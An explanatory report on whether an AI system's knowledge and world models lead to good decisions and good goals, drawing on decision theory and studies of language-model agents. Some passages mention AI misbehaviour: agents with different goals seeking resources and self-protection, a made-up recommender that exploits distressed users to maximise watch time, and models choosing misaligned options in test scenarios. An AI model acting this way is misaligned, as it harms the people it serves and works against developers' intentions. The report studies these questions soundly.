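# Does broad knowledge make an AI system decide well and pursue good goals?

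## The question and the parts of a decision

A large language model, the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from an enormous body of text. It can answer questions about law, chemistry or cookery, sometimes by combining facts that don't appear together in any one document. This report asks whether a system that understands the world well will also make good decisions, and whether it will pursue good goals because it understands why cruelty and waste are bad.

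Knowledge, good judgement and good aims are different things, though everyday speech runs them together. People say that a man who drove home drunk should have known better, as if more knowledge would have improved both his judgement and his character. A pharmacist and a poisoner may have read the same textbooks. The poisoner knows the doses and picks effective means, but his aim is bad. A kind, well-read doctor who freezes in an emergency has good aims but chooses badly. Evidence that knowledge improves choices therefore doesn't show that it improves aims, and each claim needs its own test.

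Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) reject one version of the claim about goals, that a highly intelligent machine with the goal of computing decimals of π would notice that the goal is dumb and take up art or human happiness instead. Their paper, *AGI Safety Literature Review*, surveys work on the risks from AI that equals or exceeds human intelligence across a wide range of tasks. They rely on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal.

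### Beliefs, wants and a rule for choosing

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, offers a way to keep the two claims apart. It breaks a decision into three parts. An agent's beliefs are a set of probabilities: for each state s, meaning each way the world might be, P(s) is how likely the agent takes s to be. Its utility function U is a numerical ranking of outcomes, so that U(a, s) measures how much the agent wants what happens if it does a and the world is in state s. The choice rule turns beliefs and utilities into an act. In the standard theory, which L. J. Savage set out in 1954, the agent works out for every available act

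EU(a) = Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

and does the act with the highest total. In words: multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability, and add up over the states.

The probabilities P and utilities U are separate inputs to this formula, and neither is computed from the other. Negating every utility while keeping the probabilities fixed makes the best-ranked act the worst, even though the agent has neither learned nor forgotten anything. Correcting a false belief may change the ranking of acts without changing the ranking of outcomes.

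U need not be stored in the machine as a table. It may only summarise what the machine's behaviour favours, so describing what a language model "wants" is an approximation, and sometimes a poor one. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied the same three-way split to a language model navigating a small text maze with a key and a locked door. They estimated the model's beliefs from activity inside the network and inferred its preferences from its moves. After the model had reasoned about its move, the inferred preferences predicted only 45% of moves in held-out data, with four moves to choose from.

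Wants also come in two kinds: final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help it reach a final one. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on Bostrom's book about machines that surpass human minds, describes final goals as those to which the agent tailors everything else it does. New knowledge often changes instrumental goals. A courier who hears that a bridge has closed stops trying to reach it but still wants to deliver the parcel. So when a system seems to revise its goals after learning something, it may have changed only its instrumental ones. Instrumental goals also reveal little about the final goals behind them because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, agents with very different final goals would have similar reasons to gather resources and protect themselves.

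Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing effective means to whatever goals one has. Some of the technical literature uses "intelligence" to mean much the same thing. Everitt and colleagues, following Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, define it as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, the quality of the goals does not affect how intelligent the agent is. The definition therefore allows for clever systems with bad aims, but it does not show that anyone will build one, or that good aims would fail to appear along the way for some other reason.

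Alignment is the match between the goals a system acts on and the goals its developers, its users or people at large would want it to act on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms, where the humans may be developers, users, particular communities or society as a whole. These groups can want different things, so a system can faithfully serve the firm that runs it and still be misaligned with its users.

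### What free information is worth

Even if beliefs and utilities are separate, knowing more can help an agent choose better. I. J. Good gave the classic argument for this in 1967, in "On the Principle of Total Evidence". For an ideal agent, free information never lowers expected utility, and it raises expected utility whenever it might change what the agent does. Frank Ramsey had sketched a version of this result in the 1920s, in manuscript pages published much later as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, identifies another forerunner in a neglected 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

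The proof is short, and Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, goes through it step by step. Suppose the agent can either act now, or first learn the answer e to some question at no cost and then act. Its present probability for any state is an average of the probabilities it would have after each possible answer, with likelier answers counting for more. If it acts now, it must settle on a single act, and the value of doing so is

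V(now) = maxₐ Σₑ P(e) Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s).

If it learns first, it can choose a different act after each answer:

V(learn) = Σₑ P(e) maxₐ Σₛ P(s | e) U(a, s).

The two lines differ only in where the maximum appears. The best act without information, a\*, is still available after any answer, so the best act given that answer has at least as much expected utility as a\*. This holds for every answer, so it holds on average, and V(learn) is at least as great as V(now). *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) states the same inequality more generally, for any random variable the agent might observe.

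The guarantee holds only if the observation is free and does not alter the states or spoil the acts. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and uses it up by lighting it to check. In an example that Schwarz adapts, a reader looks up the villain of a crime novel before choosing a book, and so loses the suspense that made the novel worth reading. According to *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025), the guarantee also fails in some multiplayer games, because there an agent's acts can change the probabilities of the states. It also depends on the choice rule. Evidential decision theory ranks an act by how good the news of doing it would be. Skyrms shows that an agent following this theory may turn down a free look inside a box if someone filled the box based on a prediction of the agent's choice.

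Good's theorem also requires the agent to be certain that it will update its probabilities correctly and then choose the act that is best by its own utilities. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from the evidence and then picks the act with the lowest expected utility. For this agent, each maximum in the proof becomes a minimum and the inequality reverses, so free information can make his results worse but never better. The theorem assumes competent choice and shows what knowledge adds to it, so it cannot establish that knowledge produces competent choice.

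Both sides of the inequality use the agent's own utility function, U. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) defines the value of information only for a decision-maker with a given utility function. The same news can be very valuable under one utility function and worthless under another. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* summarizes the theorem as "A Bayesian agent trusts a more informed version of itself". A Bayesian agent revises its probabilities by the rules of probability theory. The trust makes sense because the better-informed version has the same U. A bystander with a different U doesn't have this reason to welcome what the agent learns.

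### A recommender that learns about its users

For example, a system that recommends videos might have two to offer, X and Y. The user is either bored or distressed, each with probability 0.5. The system's utility function is the number of minutes watched, and it does not include the benefit to the user.

| | User is bored | User is distressed |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes watched, X | 10 | 10 |
| Minutes watched, Y | 2 | 16 |
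| Benefit to the user, X | +2 | +2 |
| Benefit to the user, Y | not needed | −6 |

Without information about the user's state, the system predicts an average of 10 minutes from X and 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 16 = 9 minutes from Y, so it shows everyone X. The expected benefit to the user is +2.

If the system can find out the state, perhaps from what the user has been typing, it still gives bored users X, since 10 minutes is more than 2, but it gives distressed users Y, since 16 is more than 10. Expected minutes rise to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 16 = 13, while expected benefit falls to 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.

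Good's theorem holds exactly here. The information gained the recommender three minutes and reduced the user's benefit by four units. The recommender made no error, since its picture of the user became more accurate and its choices improved by its own measure. If the same system had the same information but used the user's benefit as its utility function, it would still show X to distressed users and would show bored users whichever video does them more good, so the expected benefit could not drop below +2.

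Imperfect information can also change the system's choice. Suppose the system has a signal that is right with probability q, whichever state the user is in. When the signal indicates distress, Y brings an average of 16q + 2(1 − q) minutes, which exceeds 10 when q is above 4/7, or about 57%. A weaker signal would never change the system's choice, so it would be useless to the system. At 80% accuracy, the overall expected time is 11.6 minutes, and the average benefit to distressed users falls from +2 to −4.4.

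The harm in this example depends on its made-up numbers. If Y had helped distressed users, the same knowledge could have benefited both sides. The example still proves that more knowledge and competence can make things worse for the people affected. How often the goals of real systems diverge from human benefit in this way is an empirical question that a theorem about information can't answer.

The same table also shows how to distinguish poor knowledge from poor choice. If the recommender, still ignorant of the user's state, had shown everyone Y, it would have collected 9 minutes on average. A fully informed and competent recommender would have collected 13, so the shortfall is 4. Okcu and colleagues divide such a shortfall into two terms. The belief-action gap is what the agent lost compared with the best act given its own beliefs, here 10 − 9 = 1 minute. The expected value of perfect state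 information is what it would have gained by knowing the state before choosing, here 13 − 10 = 3 minutes. Better knowledge can recover the three minutes, but recovering the remaining minute requires a better choice rule. The belief-action gap was also above zero in the maze experiment. Neither term measures the user's benefit, so a recommender could reduce both to zero and still show Y to everyone in distress.

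The line between P and U is less clean than this, because agents are often unsure what they want and can find out. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* describes a 1970s treatment by Cyert and DeGroot in which the agent's utility function has an unknown parameter, and the agent updates its estimate of that parameter as evidence comes in. A designer could similarly build a recommender that maximises the user's benefit and learns exactly how large that benefit is. Learning would then, in a sense, improve what the system aims at, but it would do so because the designer had already written the user's benefit into the utility function. A recommender whose utility function counts minutes could learn the same facts and use them to predict minutes.

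### Where a language model's knowledge and conduct come from

Developers do not write probabilities or utilities into a language model by hand. Any it has come from training, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a series of stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict how passages in a very large body of text continue, and the training procedure adjusts the strengths of connections inside the network when a prediction is wrong. Most of the model's broad knowledge comes from this stage, since predicting the next line of a chemistry textbook, for example, takes some chemistry. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. Developers train it further on selected examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may depend on the judgements of people who compare answers, or on a check for correctness, as with a mathematics problem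 or a piece of code. Roughly, then, knowledge comes from predicting text and conduct comes from feedback and rewards, but pre-training also affects conduct and post-training also adds skill. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) from scratch and varied only the text about AI systems. When they added artificial documents about AIs behaving well, which made up about 1% of the training text, the share of test scenarios in which the model picked the misaligned option fell from 45% to 9%. The difference shrank after post-training but did not disappear. Bengio and colleagues report that post-training has accounted for a growing part of the improvement in what models can do since January 2025.

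## Recognising patterns, integrating information and modelling the world

A model that predicts text well may have learned to match inputs to their usual outputs, to combine facts, or to represent how some part of the world works. Any of these can look like knowledge in conversation, but some can support decisions much better than others.

Pattern recognition means sorting an input into a familiar category, or continuing it in a familiar way. A taxi driver who names a junction from a photograph is recognising a pattern. An examiner tests this ability by showing the system new examples of a kind it has seen many times.

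Information integration means combining separate facts or observations to reach conclusions that none of them supports alone. (It is unrelated to integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness.) Suppose the driver hears that a tunnel closes at 10:00, sees that it is 9:50, and knows that the tunnel is fifteen minutes away. The driver needs all three facts to conclude that the tunnel will be closed on arrival. An examiner can test for integration by asking for each fact separately and then asking a question that needs them all. A system that gets every fact right but the final question wrong knows the facts but hasn't combined them. The final question has to be new, because otherwise the system could have memorised the answer.

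A world model is an internal representation of how the environment works, which a system can use to predict the effects of events and actions. A driver relies on one when a street she has always taken becomes one-way and she works out another route to the station. Memorised routes don't help her here, so she must have learned how the streets connect, though nobody told her explicitly. To test whether a system has a world model, researchers can introduce a change that never occurred in training and ask the system to predict what happens next.

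Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), it covers video generators, learned simulators and several other kinds of model. A world model need not capture every aspect of its environment, just as a street map can leave out the hills and still help someone find the station. More importantly, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reserve the term for something that predicts how the environment will change, and do not count a representation of its present state alone.

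### Why legal moves prove little

Early on, researchers used board games to look for world models. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next move in games of Othello. The network, known as Othello-GPT, received only lists of moves, not the board or the rules. Its predictions were almost always legal moves. The researchers also trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a particular fact from a network's internal activity, and it could recover the position on the board.

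Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that legal moves can be weak evidence that a program has a model of the game it is playing. They describe a variant of Connect Four with seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, in which players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks a column at random, without any information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

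Vafa and colleagues proposed two stricter tests. The compression test takes two different sequences of moves that lead to the same position and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The distinction test takes sequences that lead to different positions and checks whether the network finds the continuations that are legal in one and illegal in the other. These continuations can be long, so checking only the next move can miss a network's failure to tell the positions apart. They re-examined two of the Othello networks, which the older tests had scored about equally, and found that the one trained on championship games did badly on both new tests while the one trained on artificial games did well.

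The same study distinguishes between combining facts and having a coherent picture of a situation. The researchers gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats, with clues such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1". GPT-4, released in 2023, solved every puzzle in which the clues fixed the seating, so it could evidently combine them. But when two different sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, GPT-4 often gave inconsistent answers about what could come next. Its score on this test, called compression, was 0.21, where a perfect model of the puzzle scores 1.

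### A street map learned from taxi rides

In the main experiment of the 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues turned records of Manhattan taxi rides into sequences, each with an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained networks from scratch to predict the next direction. The networks never saw the true map, which has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network learned from shortest paths and another from random walks.

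Both networks did very well on the older measures. Nearly every turn they predicted was legal, and for pairs of places that did not occur together in its training data, the shortest-path network found the true shortest path 97% of the time. To test detours, the researchers gave each move a set chance of being replaced by the legal move the network ranked lowest. When that chance was 10%, the share of valid routes from the shortest-path network fell from 99% to 6%. The researchers also reconstructed the map implied by the random-walk network's routes, and found streets with impossible orientations and flyovers that don't exist. They concluded that the networks were very far from having recovered the street map.

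Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-walk network and disagreed. For 99.6% of the intersections, they could tell from the network's internal activity that the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. The network also used this information. When they replaced the internal signal for the taxi's position with that for a different intersection, the next move suited the new position in 93% of 200 test scenes, compared with none without the replacement.

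The network's map was good, and the bad routes came from errors in tracking the current position on it. The network stores thousands of intersections in overlapping codes. On long rides that are still far from their destination, the signal for the true position weakens, and the signal for a wrong intersection can override it. Such situations made up 0.1% of positions in training and 5.4% in the test. Artificially strengthening the correct signal raised the share of test rides with no illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%.

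| Measure | Measured by | Shortest-path network | Random-walk network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | Vafa and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Valid routes, 10% chance of a detour at each step | Vafa and colleagues | 6% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 75% chance of a detour at each step | Vafa and colleagues | 0% | 51% |
| Intersections readable with at least 90% accuracy | Beckmann and colleagues | 12.7% | 99.6% |

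Even after the correction, the shortest-path network had almost no readable map, although it found the best routes on ordinary days. A customer who judged the two networks on ordinary rides would have picked the one that did worse when roads were closed.

Beckmann and colleagues also found that the random-walk network stores the direction of the destination separately from the map, in what they call a goal compass. Without the compass, the taxi still made legal turns but rarely reached distant destinations. When the researchers set the compass to a direction they chose, the taxi went that way, using the same map.

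### Predicting planets without learning gravity

Physics offers a harder test because a good physical law also answers questions that the data wasn't collected to answer. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be from the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton explained the orbit by a force that depends on mass and distance, and the same law covers much else. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a transformer trained on orbits resembles Kepler or Newton.

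The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions and trained a network of 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems that were not in its training data. To find out what it had learned, they used what they call an inductive bias probe. They trained the network further on a small amount of data about a new quantity, then examined its predictions for the rest. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should easily learn to predict the force on a planet, because force follows directly from the masses and the distance.

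The network's force predictions were poor. The researchers searched for the formula that best fit those predictions in each of five samples of simulated solar systems, and got five different formulas, all of them nonsense. In one formula, the force did not depend on distance. A comparison model that received the true masses and positions recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was solvable. The original network seems to have learned a patchwork of local rules that happen to predict positions well.

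The study found something similar in Othello. When trained networks had to reproduce the board, they often got squares wrong in ways that left the set of legal moves unchanged. They had kept roughly as much information about the board as predicting the next move requires. This suits the training task but causes errors on other questions, such as which player has more pieces.

In a follow-up, *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure on orbits to the design of the network. The 2025 study had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin an unrelated random code before training. The codes for neighbouring points were therefore as different as the codes for distant ones, and training only partly corrected this. Without reliable distances, the network had little chance of learning a law that depends on distance.

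Liu and colleagues instead gave the network continuous coordinates, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. With these changes, the network learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had. They then limited its input to the most recent positions. Under Newton's laws, if the time steps are short, the next position depends only on the current position and the one before it. The network developed internal representations of force when given this short history, but kept fitting curves when given a longer one.

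So it is too strong to say that transformers can't learn physical laws. But the researchers knew which law they were looking for when they chose the window, and accurate prediction did not by itself produce the more useful kind of knowledge. This matters for decisions because choosing an action means working out what would happen if one took it, and often nobody has taken it before.

### What broad competence requires

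All these experiments test whether a particular network contains a world model. Richens and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved that, under certain assumptions, any broadly competent agent must have one.

The assumptions are simple. The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of each action's outcomes never change. The agent sees the whole state and has at least two actions to choose from. It follows a rule that chooses an action given the history so far and a goal. Each goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as going to the kitchen and then switching on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. The agent can be imperfect, but for each goal its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent, where δ is between 0 and 1.

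An observer who can set such an agent goals and watch what it does can work out how the environment behaves. Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result. The observer can estimate p with an error no larger than

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The bound shrinks as the agent copes with longer goals (larger n) or fails less often (smaller δ).

The extraction works by offering the agent pairs of tasks. In a simplified version, a robot presses the button of a stiff door nine times, and each press opens the door with probability 0.3. Before starting, the robot must commit to one of two outcomes, either that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. A fully competent robot picks the more likely outcome. When r is 2, it picks "more than two", which has a 54% chance. When r is 3, it picks "at most three", which has a 73%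 chance. An observer who knows nothing about the door sees the choice change as r goes from 2 to 3, and can infer that the door's chance of opening on each press is between about 0.29 and 0.39, even though the robot never states a probability. More presses narrow the range.

For p = 0.3, a perfect agent and goals of up to 101 steps, the bound on the error is about 0.065. An agent that succeeds half as often as the best one has the same bound if it can handle goals about twice as long. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If p is 0.001, the bound for the same perfect agent and goals is about 0.0045, more than four times p. An agent could therefore meet this standard of competence and still be badly wrong about how likely a rare accident is.

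Richens and colleagues also proved that the theorem does not hold for agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to achieve its goal, and it can know this without knowing how likely success is. In their experiment, they trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model still became more accurate as the agents mastered longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment, and shows that competence at a narrower set of goals is enough.

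The theorem proves that competence across many goals requires a world model. It does not prove that a world model brings competence, and Richens and colleagues note that an agent could learn an accurate model and still plan badly. It also does not prove that the agent uses the model to plan, only that the agent's behaviour contains the model's information. The taxi networks are consistent with the theorem, since the shortest-path network did one narrow job well without a map but failed as soon as the job varied.

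The theorem implies nothing about which goals an agent pursues. The observer supplies the goal, and the proof depends on the observer being free to change it. In decision-theoretic terms, the procedure recovers the probabilities P, while the observer chooses the utilities U. Richens and colleagues remark that an accurate world model can serve any well-defined objective. This is useful for anyone who wants a capable assistant, but it also means that finding an excellent world model inside a system is no evidence that its aims are good. Some safety researchers go further and propose building a world model with no agent attached.

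### Reading the situation and choosing the wrong act

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*, tested 17 fast systems to find where decisions go wrong when a system has accurate information but still chooses badly. Most of these systems pick an action from a list in a single pass without writing out any reasoning. The researchers added one reasoning model, GPT-6.1, for comparison. They list Carnegie Mellon University as their only affiliation, and the models come from TypeSafe AI, OpenAI, Cloudflare and others, so this is not a vendor's test of its own product.

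Each test presents a moment in a task, such as a household chore in a text game or a customer-service request. The system receives the goal, the history so far and the permitted actions. The researchers ask it for the next action and, in separate questions, for facts about the same moment, such as whether the last action succeeded or what the agent is carrying. They did this for 19,663 moments.

Among the six most accurate systems, 73% to 85% of wrong actions came at moments where the system had answered every factual question correctly. This share tends to rise as reading improves, because a system that never misread anything would make all its errors after correct reading. A high share therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a system decides badly. The six systems chose wrongly in 10% to 21% of the moments where they had every fact right, which is a more informative measure. Some of those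 errors are doubtful because the answer key was too strict. In one of the text games, 96% of GPT-6.1's supposed errors after correct reading were equally good moves.

The factual questions might also have left out something the decision needed. Li and colleagues therefore built 1,200 artificial cases in which the facts settle the answer. Each case has a history that establishes eight facts, an ordered list of four rules, and an instruction to apply the first rule whose condition holds. These cases test almost only the ability to integrate information.

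TypeSafe AI's model, JEV, read the facts almost perfectly, and it chose perfectly when given a bare list of them. When it had to work from the history, it chose correctly only 79% of the time. In half of its errors, it skipped a rule that applied and used a later one. In most of the others, it acted on a true fact that was irrelevant to the procedure. Its score rose to 97% when the researchers attached its own answers to the factual questions. A few lines of ordinary code that applied the rules to those answers scored 99.6%.

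Not every system fails to integrate information. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, scored 99% straight from the history. GPT-6.1 scored 93%, and most of its errors were misreadings. The failure is also easy to fix when the rules are explicit.

The strong systems adapted to some changes in the situation better than others. When they were told that a cooking game's rules differed from the usual ones, they followed the new rules in 90% to 99% of cases. In a customer service test, the researchers edited one field in a record so that company policy required a different step. Four of the strong systems read the edited field correctly every time, but switched to the required step in only 22% to 57% of the matched cases. This is an example of the knowing-doing gap, in which a system fails to act on a correct belief that it has stated or represented.

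In open-ended tasks, JEV often lacked the right next sub-goal, such as fetching an apple before looking for the fridge. On 644 moments from the household game, it chose correctly 72% of the time. Giving it all the relevant facts raised this by 5 points, and giving it the right sub-goal raised it by 16. JEV could name the right sub-goal itself in only two thirds of cases, and even then it did not always follow it. In 37% of its errors, it had given the right facts and the right sub-goal when asked separately. JEV already had the final goal from the game, so these sub-goals were means to it, and choosing them well is a matter of competence.

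GPT-6.1 chose correctly in 95% of the same moments, and no added information raised that by more than 2.5 percentage points. But it gave the expected answer to the sub-goal question only 35% of the time, so it does not seem to reach good decisions in the way the researchers expected.

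## From correct beliefs to good decisions

A system that names the right step and then takes another has a knowing-doing gap, but a wrong act alone doesn't prove one. A cook who leaves the salt out of a stew may not have known it needed any. To find a gap, a researcher has to establish what the system believed, work out which act was best given that belief, and compare that act with what the system did. An agent that followed the expected-utility rule perfectly would have no gap, because the rule derives the act directly from the agent's beliefs and desires.

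### Pressing buttons

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026, first published in 2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, measured the gap in a task where a short calculation gives the best action. The task is a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player faces a row of coloured buttons and has 50 presses to collect as much as possible. Each press pays a random amount that varies around that button's hidden average. A player who keeps pressing the best button found so far learns nothing about the others.

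A standard rule for this problem, the upper confidence bound (UCB) rule, gives every button a score:

score(a) = average reward from a so far + α √( log t / N(a) )

Here t is the number of presses so far, N(a) is the number of those on button a, and α sets how much weight exploring gets. The second term is large for buttons that the player has rarely pressed. Untried buttons count as having an infinite score, so a player following the rule presses every button once before repeating any. In one of the paper's examples, a player has pressed blue, green and red once each, for rewards of −1.91, 1.41 and 0.45. Green gave the highest reward, but yellow and orange are untried, so the rule selects yellow.

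The researchers told Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, to write out the UCB rule, compute the scores and act on them. It played 64 games of 50 presses. The researchers counted a calculation as correct if it ranked the right button first, even if the arithmetic was slightly off. They called a press optimal if it went to the button with the highest score, and greedy if it went to the highest-scoring button among those already tried.

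The paper gives the share of correct calculations as 87% in the main text and 89% in an appendix, and the 2026 version still contains both figures. The detailed results add up to 90%:

| Share of all decisions | Greedy press | Optimal press | Other press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct calculation | 58.1% | 21.6% | 10.6% |
| Wrong calculation | 7.2% | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Of the correct calculations, 64% were followed by a greedy button press and only 24% by the optimal one. Schmied and colleagues got similar results with stronger wording, including hints that a button with an infinite score is always the better choice.

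This gap is narrower than it looks from the figures. A greedy press differs from the optimal one only while some button is still untried, so every greedy press in the table is a failure to try a new button. The same mistake can also be counted many times, because a player that stops exploring early repeats it on every later press. In separate games with ten buttons, the model tried 6.5 of them on average and explored very little after the first ten presses.

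The wording of the task mattered too. When the buttons had numbers instead of colours, the model tried almost 90% of them. In the first version of their paper, Schmied and colleagues report that the model nearly matched the UCB rule after they made it press every button at the start. It could use evidence about the buttons but did too little to gather it.

A model that reasons correctly might still draw the wrong conclusion, or it might draw the right conclusion and then do something else. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) studied agents in a simulated game of Texas poker and found mainly the first problem. The agents largely did what they had concluded, but their conclusions didn't always follow from their reasoning. If this holds more widely, some models that seem not to act on what they know have actually failed to draw the right conclusion from it.

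Schmied and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on two smaller Gemma models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The models wrote out their reasoning and pressed a button, and training made reasoning that led to higher rewards more likely. After 30,000 updates, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 12% more of the buttons. Before training, it tended to repeat whichever button appeared most often in its history, even when that button gave low rewards. When the history contained few repetitions, training cut such choices from 70% to 35%. A bonus point for each new button raised the share of buttons tried from 50% to 70%.

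According to the paper's summary, this training narrowed the knowing-doing gap. But the researchers trained the smaller models and measured the gap only in the 27-billion-parameter one, because the smaller models struggled to compute the scores. Their results show that training improved choices, but not that a model with the same knowledge came to act on it more often.

### Running an import desk for 26 weeks

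Few real decisions come with a formula for the right answer. If an agent runs a business badly for six months, you can't tell from its final costs whether it misread the situation or read it correctly and acted badly. In *STOCKTAKE*, Deb and Krishnan (2026), who both work at the company QpiAI, designed a test to separate these two failures.

The agent manages imports for an electronics firm over 26 simulated weeks. It starts with 80 units and sells about 20 a week. Each week it reads a dashboard, chooses an order size, route and supplier, and must explain the order in a few sentences. Sea freight through the Suez Canal costs about $4 a unit and takes three weeks. Air freight costs $15 a unit and arrives the following week. Each unit in stock or in transit costs $1 a week, and each unit a customer wants when the firm is out of stock costs $20.

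The agent sees only the symptoms of trouble in six areas: demand, the main supplier's health, freight rates, port congestion, product quality and the state of the canal. A few of these symptoms are misleading. The supplier's scorecard always rates the supplier one grade healthier than it is, and for one week a false alarm at the canal looks exactly like a real closure. The program fixes all these events in advance from a random seed, and the agent can't change them, so several players can face the same 26 weeks.

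Deb and Krishnan compare each agent with two reference players. The first ignores every symptom and orders enough to bring its stock, including units already on order, up to a fixed level of about 93. The second, which they call a fair oracle, sees only what the agent sees. It keeps a probability for each possible state of the six hidden factors and updates these probabilities every week by Bayes' rule. Then it simulates about 200 possible futures, calculates the cost of a short list of actions in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. Earlier tests of this kind had no reference player, or had one that knew facts the agent never saw. With the better-informed player, an agent could fall short because it lacked those facts or because it chose badly, and its score didn't show which.

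With C for total cost, the agent's score is

skill = (C_simple − C_agent) / (C_simple − C_oracle).

On one seed, the simple rule, which reads no symptoms, spent $9,101 and the oracle averaged $6,932. Claude Sonnet 5, from Anthropic, spent $8,539. It saved $562 of the $2,169 that the oracle saved on average, for a skill score of 0.26. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the simple rule, and a negative score means it did worse. Scores above 1 are possible because the oracle makes good bets that sometimes lose.

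To find out what each agent believed, the researchers had another language model read the agent's weekly explanations and list the problems it named as current. This grader had no access to the true state of the world. Four models each played 50 seeds.

| Model | Hidden failures detected | Average delay in weeks | Skill score | Seeds where it beat the simple rule | Stock ran out in correctly diagnosed weeks |
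|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 0.40 | 0.62 | 42 of 50 | 26% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.49 | 40 of 50 | 34% |
| Grok 4.5 | 87% | 0.32 | −0.13 | 21 of 50 | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84% | 0.32 | −0.23 | 28 of 50 | 26% |

All four models detected trouble about equally often, usually in the week it began. The two that detected it fastest scored lower than a rule that doesn't detect trouble at all.

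Some of the losses came from doing too little. On the seed in the worked case, Claude Sonnet 5 identified the port congestion in week 16 and skipped its sea order. By week 22 it had been out of stock for two weeks, but it still ordered nothing because it was counting on 104 units in transit, which were stuck behind the congestion it had identified. It ended four weeks in a row with no stock, at a cost of $660 to $823 a week. The oracle kept placing modest orders, which arrived as the port cleared.

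Other losses came from overreacting. DeepSeek-V4-Pro correctly recognised a canal closure that lasted two weeks. It locked in freight rates for four weeks, flew in extra units and ordered 80 more by sea, although 117 were already on the way and customers were buying about 20 a week. The agent was still paying for this response after the closure ended in week 5, and it finished with a skill score of −1.45.

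One model can make both kinds of mistake. Claude Sonnet 5 did worse than the simple rule on nine seeds, and on each of them it spent more on air freight than it lost overall against the rule. About nine in ten of those air orders came during a real disruption, so it was mostly overpaying to fix real problems. GPT-5.4 tended to make the opposite mistake. On 87% of the seeds with a price spike, it never locked in freight rates, although it mentioned the spikes in its explanations.

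Deb and Krishnan also report a knowing-doing rate, the share of correctly diagnosed weeks in which the stock still ran out. It reached 34% to 43% on the seeds with long port congestion. They rightly warn against ranking models by it. An agent that buys far too much rarely runs out, which is how Grok 4.5 could have the lowest rate and a negative skill score. The rate also depends on how severe the trouble is, because severe trouble is both easier to notice and more likely to exhaust the stock. Claude Sonnet 5 ran out in 34% of the troubled weeks that it diagnosed and in 19% of those that it missed, and the other three models show the same pattern. A shortage can also result from an order placed weeks earlier.

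Each model played each seed only once, so the results can't separate consistent mistakes from error-incoherence, the part of a model's error that varies between attempts. The differences in average skill are probably too large to be noise, but the score on any one seed could be noise.

The more serious caveat is that the oracle gets the same dashboard as the agents but is also given the true probabilities that drive the simulation. These include the 0.85 probability that a congested port stays congested from one week to the next, for eight weeks at most. The language models get a description in words instead of these probabilities. Deb and Krishnan disclose this difference but still conclude that the agents fail mainly in acting, not in estimating the state of the world.

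That conclusion goes further than their evidence. An agent that names port congestion has a correct belief about the present, but to choose an order it also needs to know how long the congestion is likely to last, which the detection score doesn't measure. In week 16, Claude Sonnet 5 planned to look again "once conditions hopefully ease". This may have been a poor forecast rather than a failure to act on a good one. A world model has to predict change, so some of the apparent lack of skill could be a lack of knowledge. The detection score also doesn't penalize false alarms, so an agent that complained about the port every week would get credit for spotting every episode of congestion immediately.

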